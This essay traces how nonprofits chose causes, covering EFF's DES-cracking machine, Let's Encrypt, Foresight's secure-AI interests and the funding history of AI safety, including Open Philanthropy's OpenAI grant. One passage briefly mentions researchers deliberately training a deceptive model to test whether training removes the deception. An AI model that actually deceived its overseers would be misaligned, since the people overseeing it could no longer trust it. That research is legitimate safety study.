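Foresight has found new subjects and donors. In 2026, assessors for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI, recommended more money for Foresight than its entire 2013 revenue, without adjusting for inflation. Its gatherings had attracted people with wider interests long before that. Bostrom spoke at one in 2001, when AI safety hardly existed as a field. Giving such people a place to meet may have mattered more than anything Foresight did for nanotechnology itself, though its founders did not choose nanotechnology for that purpose.

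## What the choice of cryptography led to

Cryptography already worked when nonprofits took it up, so they could get results much sooner than the Foresight Institute could with nanotechnology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took it up to defend people's right to use it, the founders of Let's Encrypt to get every website to use it, and Foresight in the hope that it would make AI safer.

### A machine to win an argument

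Mitch Kapor, who funded the creation of Foresight's two offshoots in 1991, had co-founded EFF in 1990 to defend civil liberties on computer networks. Much of EFF's work in the 1990s concerned US limits on encryption. Companies could export encryption products freely only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. To export anything stronger, they had to include "key recovery", which would let a third party such as the police read the messages. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, companies were reluctant to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions, so the limits often weakened what Americans could buy too.

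Each bit of a key is a 1 or a 0, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977, used 56 bits, allowing 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) keys. Officials claimed that even governments could not decrypt DES messages, or that decrypting one would take months and a network of computers worth millions of dollars. If they were right, few people needed longer keys.

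EFF began to test this claim in 1997. Its co-founder John Gilmore led a project that connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. EFF announced in July 1998 that the machine had taken less than a year to build and had cost less than $250,000. It tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

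At that speed, the machine would need about nine and a half days to try every key, and on average it would find the right one halfway through. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) put the average at 4.5 days. EFF was a little lucky to find the contest key after about a quarter of the search, but even the full nine and a half days would have refuted the officials. A machine this fast could try every 40-bit key, the longest that companies could freely export, in about 12 seconds, but would need around 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

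Cryptographers were not surprised, because they had been saying for 20 years that DES keys were too short. EFF had now put that technical argument in a form that politicians could understand. Bruce Schneier thought the most newsworthy part was how little EFF had spent. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, pointed out that nobody could hide a huge network of volunteers, so nobody could use one to read real secrets. A single machine, though, could be kept in a basement.

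The government relaxed most of its export limits in January 2000, but it is hard to say how much the machine contributed. Software companies wanted the same change because the limits reduced their sales. EFF had also backed a lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his encryption code, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export rules violated free speech. The government had started looking for a successor to DES in 1997, before the machine existed. EFF probably hastened a change that was already coming. That is still a good return on $250,000, the same sum as Foresight's unclaimed Grand Prize, though EFF had an advantage over Foresight because its machine needed no new science.

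### Encrypting the web

The right to use encryption does not help people who find it too expensive or too much trouble. *Let's Encrypt*, an account by the project's founders (Aas, Barnes and colleagues), reports that browsers still loaded 55–70% of web pages without encryption in 2015. Anyone on the network between a reader and the website could see or alter those pages.

A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. The certificate is a signed file that confirms an encryption key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. In 2015 the five largest charged an average of $178 a year for a single site, and administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate. About 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

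Josh Aas, who then worked at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, noticed the gap in 2012, when engineers drafting a new version of the web's basic protocol disagreed about whether it should require encryption. Aas thought it should. Aas (2016), in *Let's Encrypt: Why create a free, automated, and open CA?*, recalls that he found one objection particularly good: certificates cost so much money and took so much effort that a requirement would shut many sites out. He felt he could not keep arguing for encryption unless he helped solve that problem.

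Aas took the best argument against what he wanted and asked what would have to change for it to be wrong, rather than comparing causes or counting papers. This is a useful way to find a neglected problem.

He and his colleague Eric Rescorla considered campaigning, writing new standards and asking the existing authorities to behave differently. They expected none of these to achieve much soon because the authorities had little incentive to change, so they decided to start their own authority. A group at EFF and the University of Michigan was already developing a way to issue certificates automatically. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) to run Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015.

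A program on the website's server requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt tests whether the program controls the site and then issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, which the program renews before it expires. No employee has to do anything, so Let's Encrypt can afford to charge nothing. Charging nothing also makes the automation more useful, since a company that hosts millions of sites can switch on encryption for all of them without arranging millions of payments. An older authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but nobody had combined them with full automation.

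The founders also avoided a coordination problem that had defeated other free schemes. DANE, a 2012 standard, required changes to both browsers and websites, and neither browser makers nor website owners had much reason to go first. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, and an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for them, so existing browsers accepted them from the start.

ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018. In January 2019 its certificates covered 155 million site names, which works out at about two cents per name per year.

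### How much of the rise was its doing

ISRG's *10 years* (2025) reports that the share of web connections using encryption rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years and then levelled off. In the United States it is close to 95%. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) gives a higher starting point of 39% of page loads, perhaps because he counts from a later date, but the share at least doubled from either starting point.

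Let's Encrypt's certificates account directly for only a small part of this rise. In January 2019 they protected 3.6% of the new secure connections made by Firefox beta users. If about 80% of page loads were encrypted, Let's Encrypt protected roughly 3% of all page loads, compared with a total rise of 40 to 50 percentage points. This estimate is rough because a browser may open several connections to load one page. But *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), by researchers at Google and the University of California, San Diego, likewise found that a minority of popular sites accounted for most encrypted page visits. Popular sites mostly bought their certificates elsewhere.

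Other people were also pushing for encryption. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) attributes an "encryption rush" to the revelations in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017) describes how browser makers promoted encryption through outreach, tools for developers and changes to the browsers themselves.

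Let's Encrypt looks much more important when measured by sites instead of visits. By 2019 it served 58% of the active site names that had certificates. Aertsen and colleagues, who had no part in the project, found that 98% of the certificates in its first year went to sites outside the million most popular. More than 90% of the sites it served at hosting companies were on shared servers, the cheapest kind of hosting, whose customers were the least likely to pay $178. Three companies hosted 47% of all the sites with its certificates, so it reached millions of small sites largely because it made adoption an easy decision for a few large companies.

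Let's Encrypt probably also affected popular sites indirectly. Browsers now warn people about pages that lack encryption, and Aas and colleagues credit the spread of HTTPS with making this possible. Such warnings would have been hard to justify when a certificate cost more than many small sites earned. They put pressure on every site to encrypt, including those that use another certificate authority. The 3% is therefore too low an estimate of Let's Encrypt's effect, but Let's Encrypt was not responsible for the whole rise, and Aas himself says that ISRG "can't claim all the credit".

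Encryption also helps people who misuse the web. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving up passwords, had HTTPS by 2019, and many used Let's Encrypt's certificates. The founders reply that a certificate authority cannot see what a site publishes from day to day and that browsers are better placed to warn visitors. This is reasonable, but a dishonest site is still dangerous even when a certificate confirms which site a visitor has reached.

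### Foresight and the safety of AI

Foresight's interest in the subject is older than Let's Encrypt. The Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology, one of the two offshoots that Kapor paid for, left no easily traceable results. Foresight's interest is easier to follow in the work of Mark Miller, a computer scientist who wrote with Drexler in the 1980s about markets inside computer systems. Miller later developed a way of building secure software in which a program can use only what somebody has explicitly given it. A calendar program given access to one file cannot read the others, even if an attacker takes it over. The same restriction could limit the damage an AI system does with somebody's computer.

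Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, developed these ideas in the book *Gaming the Future*. They wanted people and AI systems to cooperate voluntarily, using technology that makes cheating difficult, rather than rely on one powerful authority to keep everyone safe.

Foresight held annual workshops on advanced AI from 2017 to 2019, mostly about policy and about coordination between companies and great powers. Then many other groups began working on AI governance. Foresight looks for neglected subjects that suit its community, so it turned to the overlap between computer security and AI safety and held workshops on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and 2023. It later considered reviving the coordination workshops because advanced AI seemed to be arriving sooner.

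One technique that interests people on this border is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose an AI company says that its secret model passed a safety test. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that identifies them without disclosing them. A computer can then translate the claim "these hidden weights match the fingerprint and pass the test" into a puzzle about colouring a map. Three colours are enough to give every pair of neighbouring regions different colours only if the claim is true, and anyone who knows the weights can work out how. The proof goes like this:

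1. The company colours the map, swaps the three colours around at random, and locks each region's colour in a digital envelope, which it can open later but cannot alter.
2. An outside checker picks one border at random.
3. The company opens the envelopes for the two regions that share the border. The colours must differ.
4. They repeat the process with a new random swap each time, so the checker can never piece the whole map together.

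An honest company always passes. If the claim is false, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, so on a map with *m* borders, a dishonest company passes *k* rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵏ. With 1,000 borders and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1 in 22,000. The checker sees only pairs of different colours in random order and learns nothing about the weights.

The map for a real AI model would be unmanageably large, so researchers use more efficient methods. Even these usually take far more computing than running the model. The proof also covers only the calculation, so it doesn't show that the safety test is a good one. A company could also pass the test with one model and sell another, unless customers could check the fingerprint too.

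The Foresight Institute now lists Secure AI among its focus areas and offers grants. It is hard to trace any change in how AI companies build or check their systems to those grants or to the workshops. The work is recent, and a meeting can influence a researcher in ways nobody records. But Foresight has no measure of success comparable to the code EFF broke or the rising percentage ISRG could point to. It could choose one, such as how many grant recipients' tools AI companies use two years later, or how much cheaper the proofs have become.

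### A settled technology becomes unsettled

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along, even though web encryption looked like a solved problem by 2025. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

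The remedy already existed because cryptographers had been preparing for a different danger, quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster. A large enough one could break the methods that most websites rely on, so the US standards agency NIST had published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. The new weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both companies now plan to move their systems to them by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

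Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of national security systems to do the same. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Switching to better encryption later can't protect data that somebody has already copied, so a medical record that should stay private for 20 years is exposed if a thief copies it today and can decrypt it in ten. Certificates are less urgent because an attacker has to forge one while the connection is being made, but replacing them everywhere takes years.

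Let's Encrypt had started on that work before the announcement. A typical secure connection carries five signatures and two public keys, and post-quantum versions would increase its size to more than 10 kilobytes, enough to slow some connections and break others. Let's Encrypt's solution is to sign certificates in large batches and have each site show a short proof that its certificate belongs to a signed batch. The proof stays short because each step halves the number of entries, as in a knockout tournament, so a batch of a million certificates needs only about 20 steps.

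In June 2026, Let's Encrypt planned to begin testing late that year and have a production system ready in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026). In November, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, its largest single investment in this work. The day after the NSA's warning, Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) set early February 2027 as the target for general release. That was two months away, which left too little time to design such a system from scratch. The document also recommended longer keys for the older kinds of certificate in the meantime.

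The new methods will also need continued scrutiny. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack was found before any system in use depended on HAWK. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now means being able to change algorithms quickly, whichever one is in favour. DES shows what can happen otherwise. Experts had doubted it since the 1970s, but in late 1997 it was still in 747 encryption products, between a third and a half of the market.

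AI safety measures that use cryptography can fail if someone breaks it. The digital envelopes that hide data in a zero-knowledge proof are only as strong as the mathematics behind them. Buterin's proposed off switch for AI chips would be useless once somebody could forge the weekly approvals that keep the chips running. Because a chip is harder to update than a website, funders of such devices should ask how the owner would replace the algorithm.

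EFF published its machine's complete design in a book, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept details of their discovery secret. Both choices were sensible. When EFF published, officials were denying that DES was weak, cryptographers already knew how to attack it, and longer keys were available. In 2026 the government accepted the findings and was already acting on them, but the attacks were new and most websites had not yet switched. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing which systems to replace first.

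In 2020, someone had to maintain the web's encryption system and prepare its replacement. A funder could still reasonably have moved its money elsewhere, because the share of encrypted traffic had stopped rising, large companies supported the work, and an extra dollar would have seemed to do little. By the end of 2025, more than 700 million websites depended on Let's Encrypt. The €1 million from Germany comes to less than a fifth of a cent per website.

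## What the choice of AI safety led to

AI safety is harder to measure than encrypted connections, which ISRG could count. But AI has become a large industry since the first institute chose it, so there is more to examine than there was with nanotechnology. The institutes and funders also wrote openly about their grants, board seats and changes of mind.

### From building AI to worrying about it

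By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people, which Yudkowsky hoped would arrive before nanotechnology. By 2003 most of its research was about aligning such AI with human values.

The change was gradual. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) already asked whether creating such a mind would benefit the world, and described design features meant to make it benevolent. In late 2002, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised how dangerous they were. An institute that depends on one person's ideas can change direction as soon as that person does, which was fortunate here but could just as easily lead an institute the wrong way.

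MIRI then spent years finding people who shared its worry. Yudkowsky's essays led to the community blog LessWrong, which grew out of a group blog FHI had started in 2006. MIRI also co-founded an annual conference and, from 2013, ran workshops on the mathematics of alignment. In 2015 Karnofsky and his colleagues put its annual budget at only about $1 million, the same as FHI's.

FHI provided an academic setting for work on AI safety. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. In January 2011 it held its first conference specifically on AI. Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind gave a talk there, and participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

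Little of the money for this came from funders who had chosen AI safety. According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from an Oxford school that studied the century's large problems. Another 20% came from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted research on the risks of relying on shared catastrophe models, and private donors gave the rest. Bostrom published the field's most influential book before the large AI safety grants began. A funder who wants another such book might do better to give a few good thinkers several years of freedom than to invite proposals on a chosen topic.

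### How a sceptical funder changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. He found them interesting but noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had good objections they had not bothered to write down. In 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI that included his best guess at the main objection. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Karnofsky thought people might instead build "tools" that would offer information and leave the decisions to their users.

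Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes what happened next. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that most of their colleagues dismissed MIRI's worries out of lack of interest or fear of looking unserious, rather than for any particular reason. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, since its message was much like MIRI's. Instead, Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem with aligning AI to human values. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw relied on his distinction between tools and agents. The Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015 convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the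 risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

This correction was sensible, and it applies to other technologies too. Few scientists had looked closely at Drexler's factory either, so their silence was weak evidence about whether it would work. But Karnofsky also decided to give more weight to arguments that interested people in effective altruism. That would help him notice the next neglected problem sooner, though it would also make him rely more on one community's judgment. If a subject has no outside experts, a funder has nobody independent to consult when that community is wrong.

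### The 2015 grant programme

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk said that seeing so many leading researchers agree had persuaded him to give $10 million. The institute offered about $6 million of this in a first round of grants, which drew nearly 300 applicants.

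Experts reviewed the proposals in two rounds, a process that the institute's president called "grueling" in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). On 1 July 2015 the institute named 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over up to three years. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the average award was a little under $190,000. Research topics included how AI systems could learn human preferences from behaviour, how to explain AI decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of autonomous weapons. One of the smaller awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It was enough for a part-time researcher for a year, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015).

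Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total. Its staff and their adviser Dario Amodei had read first-round applications and thought that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. The money also worked around a restriction on Musk's gift, which had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount every year, so funding any one-year project would have left part of the later money unused. Open Philanthropy made it possible to fund shorter projects and persuaded many teams to spread their work over a longer period.

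The staff thought the panel had chosen well and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in the field. FHI's researchers still received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. The staff found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the Future of Life Institute had led them to expect. They noticed a conflict in that institute's position, since it wanted both their honest advice and their money.

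The first programme to pay mainstream academics for AI safety research funded relatively little work on deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. The organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, which made applying less worthwhile for well-funded laboratories. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This was the programme's worst weakness, and it looks more serious now that deep learning is the method behind the most capable AI systems.

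### Larger grants and a seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main funder. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It also helped start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises governments.

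FHI's problems with its university continued despite the money. The institute grew to about 40 staff, but a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent because the philosophy faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left the university by the time FHI closed in April 2024, and it continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI. A funder considering a university institute should find out how long the university takes to hire.

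The most controversial grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory working mainly to advance AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, eight times MIRI's grant that year. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this wider partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over the outcome than an organisation that worked only on risk.

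Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but it is less clear how much influence its money bought. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, and the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The board had the formal power to remove Altman but could not enforce its decision against the company's employees and investors.

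In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but it has not published an answer. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that legal limits may prevent him from saying more. Outsiders have too little public evidence to tell whether the seat was worth $30 million.

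### What the money changed

Many of the people who received these grants already cared about AI safety, so their later work does not show what effect the grants had. Measuring that effect requires comparing them with similar people who received no grant.

The 2015 programme might allow such a comparison for research topics. Several winning projects, including ones led by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, explored how AI could learn what people value. By 2023 companies commonly used people's judgments to train language models, according to Vox. It is unclear how much the programme contributed to this, because Christiano was working at OpenAI by 2017 and might have pursued similar ideas anyway.

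A researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them, since reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally. If many more of the winners were publishing on AI safety five years later, the money probably made a difference. Some losers would have found other funders, as Open Philanthropy expected, which would correctly reduce the programme's measured effect. With so few projects, though, the comparison could detect only a large effect. If 40% of 37 winners and 20% of 37 losers stayed in the field, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

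The evidence on careers is mostly anecdotal. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader noticed how often people who had entered the field credited personal encouragement at workshops and other events in their accounts. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who recruited or led staff there. Most of the 18 had come forward because of an earlier article on the subject. Studies like these can show what applicants find difficult but not what a workshop achieved, because people who attended one and lost interest are unlikely to volunteer.

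EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's figures, reports that 37% of the students in a 2022 course now work full-time in AI safety. Many of them may already have been heading into the field. To estimate its effect, a course with too many good applicants could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then contact both those it accepted and those it rejected three years later. If 37% of the accepted group and 30% of the rejected group were working in the field, the course would have changed the careers of seven students in every hundred. At $2,000 a student, each changed career would cost about $29,000. Counting all 37 as changed careers would give a misleadingly low cost of about $5,400 each.

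FHI has the most evidence of influence on policy staff. Eight of its researchers were invited to speak to the UK Parliament, and several junior ones worked temporarily in government as technology advisers. In 2021 FHI helped write a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Sandberg thinks the pandemic had made officials much more interested in such risks, so FHI may have benefited from a change it didn't cause.

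Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown centre, later became a senior aide in the Biden White House and then head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. He had already run a government research agency, so he might have risen as far without the centre. Senior posts can hardly be assigned by lottery to test this. Researchers could instead look for unusual wording that moved from an adviser's memo into a rule. The mention of encrypted blueprints in Foresight's guidelines, for example, resembles a clause in the 2003 nanotechnology law. Researchers could also ask civil servants which options the government was considering before the adviser arrived.

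### Ten foundations with other priorities

In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) lists Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network among the members. The foundations chose democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security as their priorities, and did not include the risk of human extinction.

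| Funder | Money | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, humanities, labour, security |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in 2026 | Life sciences, "AI resilience", jobs, community programmes |

Humanity AI also has a different idea of who should choose. It is looking for neglected people, rather than for neglected problems as Open Philanthropy did. In September 2026 it invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million, or 2% of its promised total, for projects on education, on labour and the economy, and on the humanities, arts and culture (Humanity AI, 2026). Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires the people most affected by the technology to set the goals and lead the work, and especially welcomes applicants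 who have never thought they had a role in shaping AI.

Funders who take the two approaches can disagree even when they accept the same facts. Suppose software that schedules warehouse shifts makes life worse for a million workers. A funder trying to prevent the largest expected loss of life would ignore this problem if AI had even a small chance of killing everybody, but one who thinks people should have a say in the technology that governs their working day would make it one of their top priorities. Applying the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability does not settle the disagreement, because somebody first has to decide what counts as important.

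A donor's source of wealth also seems to matter. In a 2023 survey of AI philanthropy, ABC News reported that technology billionaires tended to fund work on AI's benefits, while foundations without technology fortunes concentrated on its harms. Musk and Moskovitz were exceptions. The pattern has continued. By mid-May 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife had donated computing capacity worth $108.3 million to universities and nonprofits, according to Observer. Donors may favour what they know, but people who sell a product also benefit from funding its uses.

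The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls OpenAI, does some of both. In May 2026 it committed $250 million to help workers and economies cope with disruption from AI, according to CNA's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. In October it gave another $50 million to 163 community groups, as it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026). The groups may use any company's AI tools or none.

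### One community and one main funder

Critics say that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, decided which questions counted as AI safety. MIRI is a good example of the dependence they mean. Open Philanthropy had given it $14.7 million by July 2022, while EA Forum lists just under $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy provided about 90% of the money from these three sources, though MIRI had other donors. ABC News also described Open Philanthropy as the majority funder of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

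Open Philanthropy was aware of the danger. It wrote in 2017 that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's money, and that it was less comfortable with its share at some other AI grantees than at OpenAI. It has also supported researchers who disagreed with one another. At FHI, a sympathetic main funder gave researchers more freedom to choose their topics, but researchers with that freedom still know who will decide on the next grant. One way to measure the funder's influence would be to see whether groups change topics when Open Philanthropy's stated interests change, and whether groups with other donors change as much.

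A second complaint is that worry about extinction drew attention away from the harms AI already causes. The difference in funding was certainly large. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, whose research on facial recognition found racial and gender bias, each founded an organisation to study such harms. ABC News lists $3.7 million in initial funding for Gebru's and at least $1.9 million for Buolamwini's. Together, these amounts are less than a fifth of the OpenAI grant.

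If Open Philanthropy had rejected AI safety, it would more likely have funded pandemic preparedness or farm animal welfare, which it was already comparing with AI, than work on bias in facial recognition. AI safety may therefore not have taken money from work on bias. It could still have taken legislators' attention, since parliamentary committees have limited time. Someone could test this by checking whether legislators spent less time on bias after the 2023 warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The test would have to account for the possibility that interest in every kind of AI risk grew after ChatGPT's release.

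Some of the dispute is about what the name "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a simple definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations usually talk about their field. If everyone adopted the simple definition, Gebru's research would belong to the field and the two groups could more easily apply for the same grants. The boundary is already less firm than it was. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companion apps.

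The most detailed study of the AI safety community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues examined how AI safety researchers do this through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. In their opening example, a student joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI because of it, and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach people who make decisions about AI.

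Ahmed and colleagues show how an idea can gain support without much outside testing. But most scientific fields also recruit students, hold competitions and publish for their own members. The researchers deliberately leave out other communities, including AI ethics researchers, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. They also report that the community survived the 2022 bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which ended one of its largest sources of money. A field held together only by grants would probably have shrunk more.

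The summary of Ahmed's later interview in *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency* goes further, describing a community that sustains itself by reproducing a sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China. People who benefit from alarm have a reason to repeat it, but some of the urgency was justified, since both the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. The best way to test an urgent claim is to give it a date and check whether it has come true by then.

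Some insiders share the concern about insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking for their own views rather than other people's. The mistakes they saw in their field included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, a lack of independent thought and neglect of policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths.

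When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, as it had disclosed Beckstead's work with Drexler. In a new field, the people who know most about a subject often know each other, so a funder can't avoid every conflict of interest. But Open Philanthropy could have asked someone with no ties to either organisation to write a case against the grant, and published it.

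Papers from AI companies also have a problem with independence. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) reports that the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can discuss. If they are right, philanthropists might help by funding research that companies would rather not publish, provided the philanthropists' fortunes do not depend on those companies.

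### Did concern about AI help to start a race?

The most serious criticism is that people who worried about AI helped create the companies now competing to build it. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference. Musk paid for the 2015 safety grants and was an early backer of OpenAI. All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, and said they left to build a company that put safety first.

Moskovitz puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy's money at "effectively 0%". This seems right, since OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant was announced. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. At OpenAI's 2018 spending rate, $30 million would last about seven months, so the grant is unlikely to have changed the timing by years.

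Extra money could have improved OpenAI's chance of a lucky result only if it paid for experiments that OpenAI could not have funded otherwise. If each $1 million experiment had a 1% chance of producing an impressive model, 30 such experiments would give a 26% chance of at least one success. But Moskovitz recalls Altman's attitude as friendly and unhurried, which suggests that OpenAI had other options.

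That recollection also supports a different objection. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI did not really need the money, it gained an endorsement instead, which might have made people who cared about AI risk feel better about working there. Moskovitz's argument about fundraising does not answer this objection. Hiring records might, if they showed how many early employees came from the AI safety community and whether more applied after the grant.

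Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that a lack of experiments on the most advanced models was holding up safety research. This gave the founders a better argument for building AI than a wish to keep up with OpenAI. Kaplan's colleagues were planning to deliberately train a deceptive model to see whether ordinary training would remove the deception, an experiment that requires an actual model. The argument supports giving safety researchers access to advanced models, but it is a weaker reason to sell them, although sales and investment pay for the computing. When Kaplan spoke to Vox, Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion and hoped to raise up to $5 billion more.

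Anthropic created a trust whose members would eventually choose most of its directors and would own no shares in the company, which gives some protection against commercial pressure. However, Vox noted that the first trustees came disproportionately from effective altruism, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was then on the company's board. The arrangement did more to separate control from profit than to make the company independent of the community that had supported its founders.

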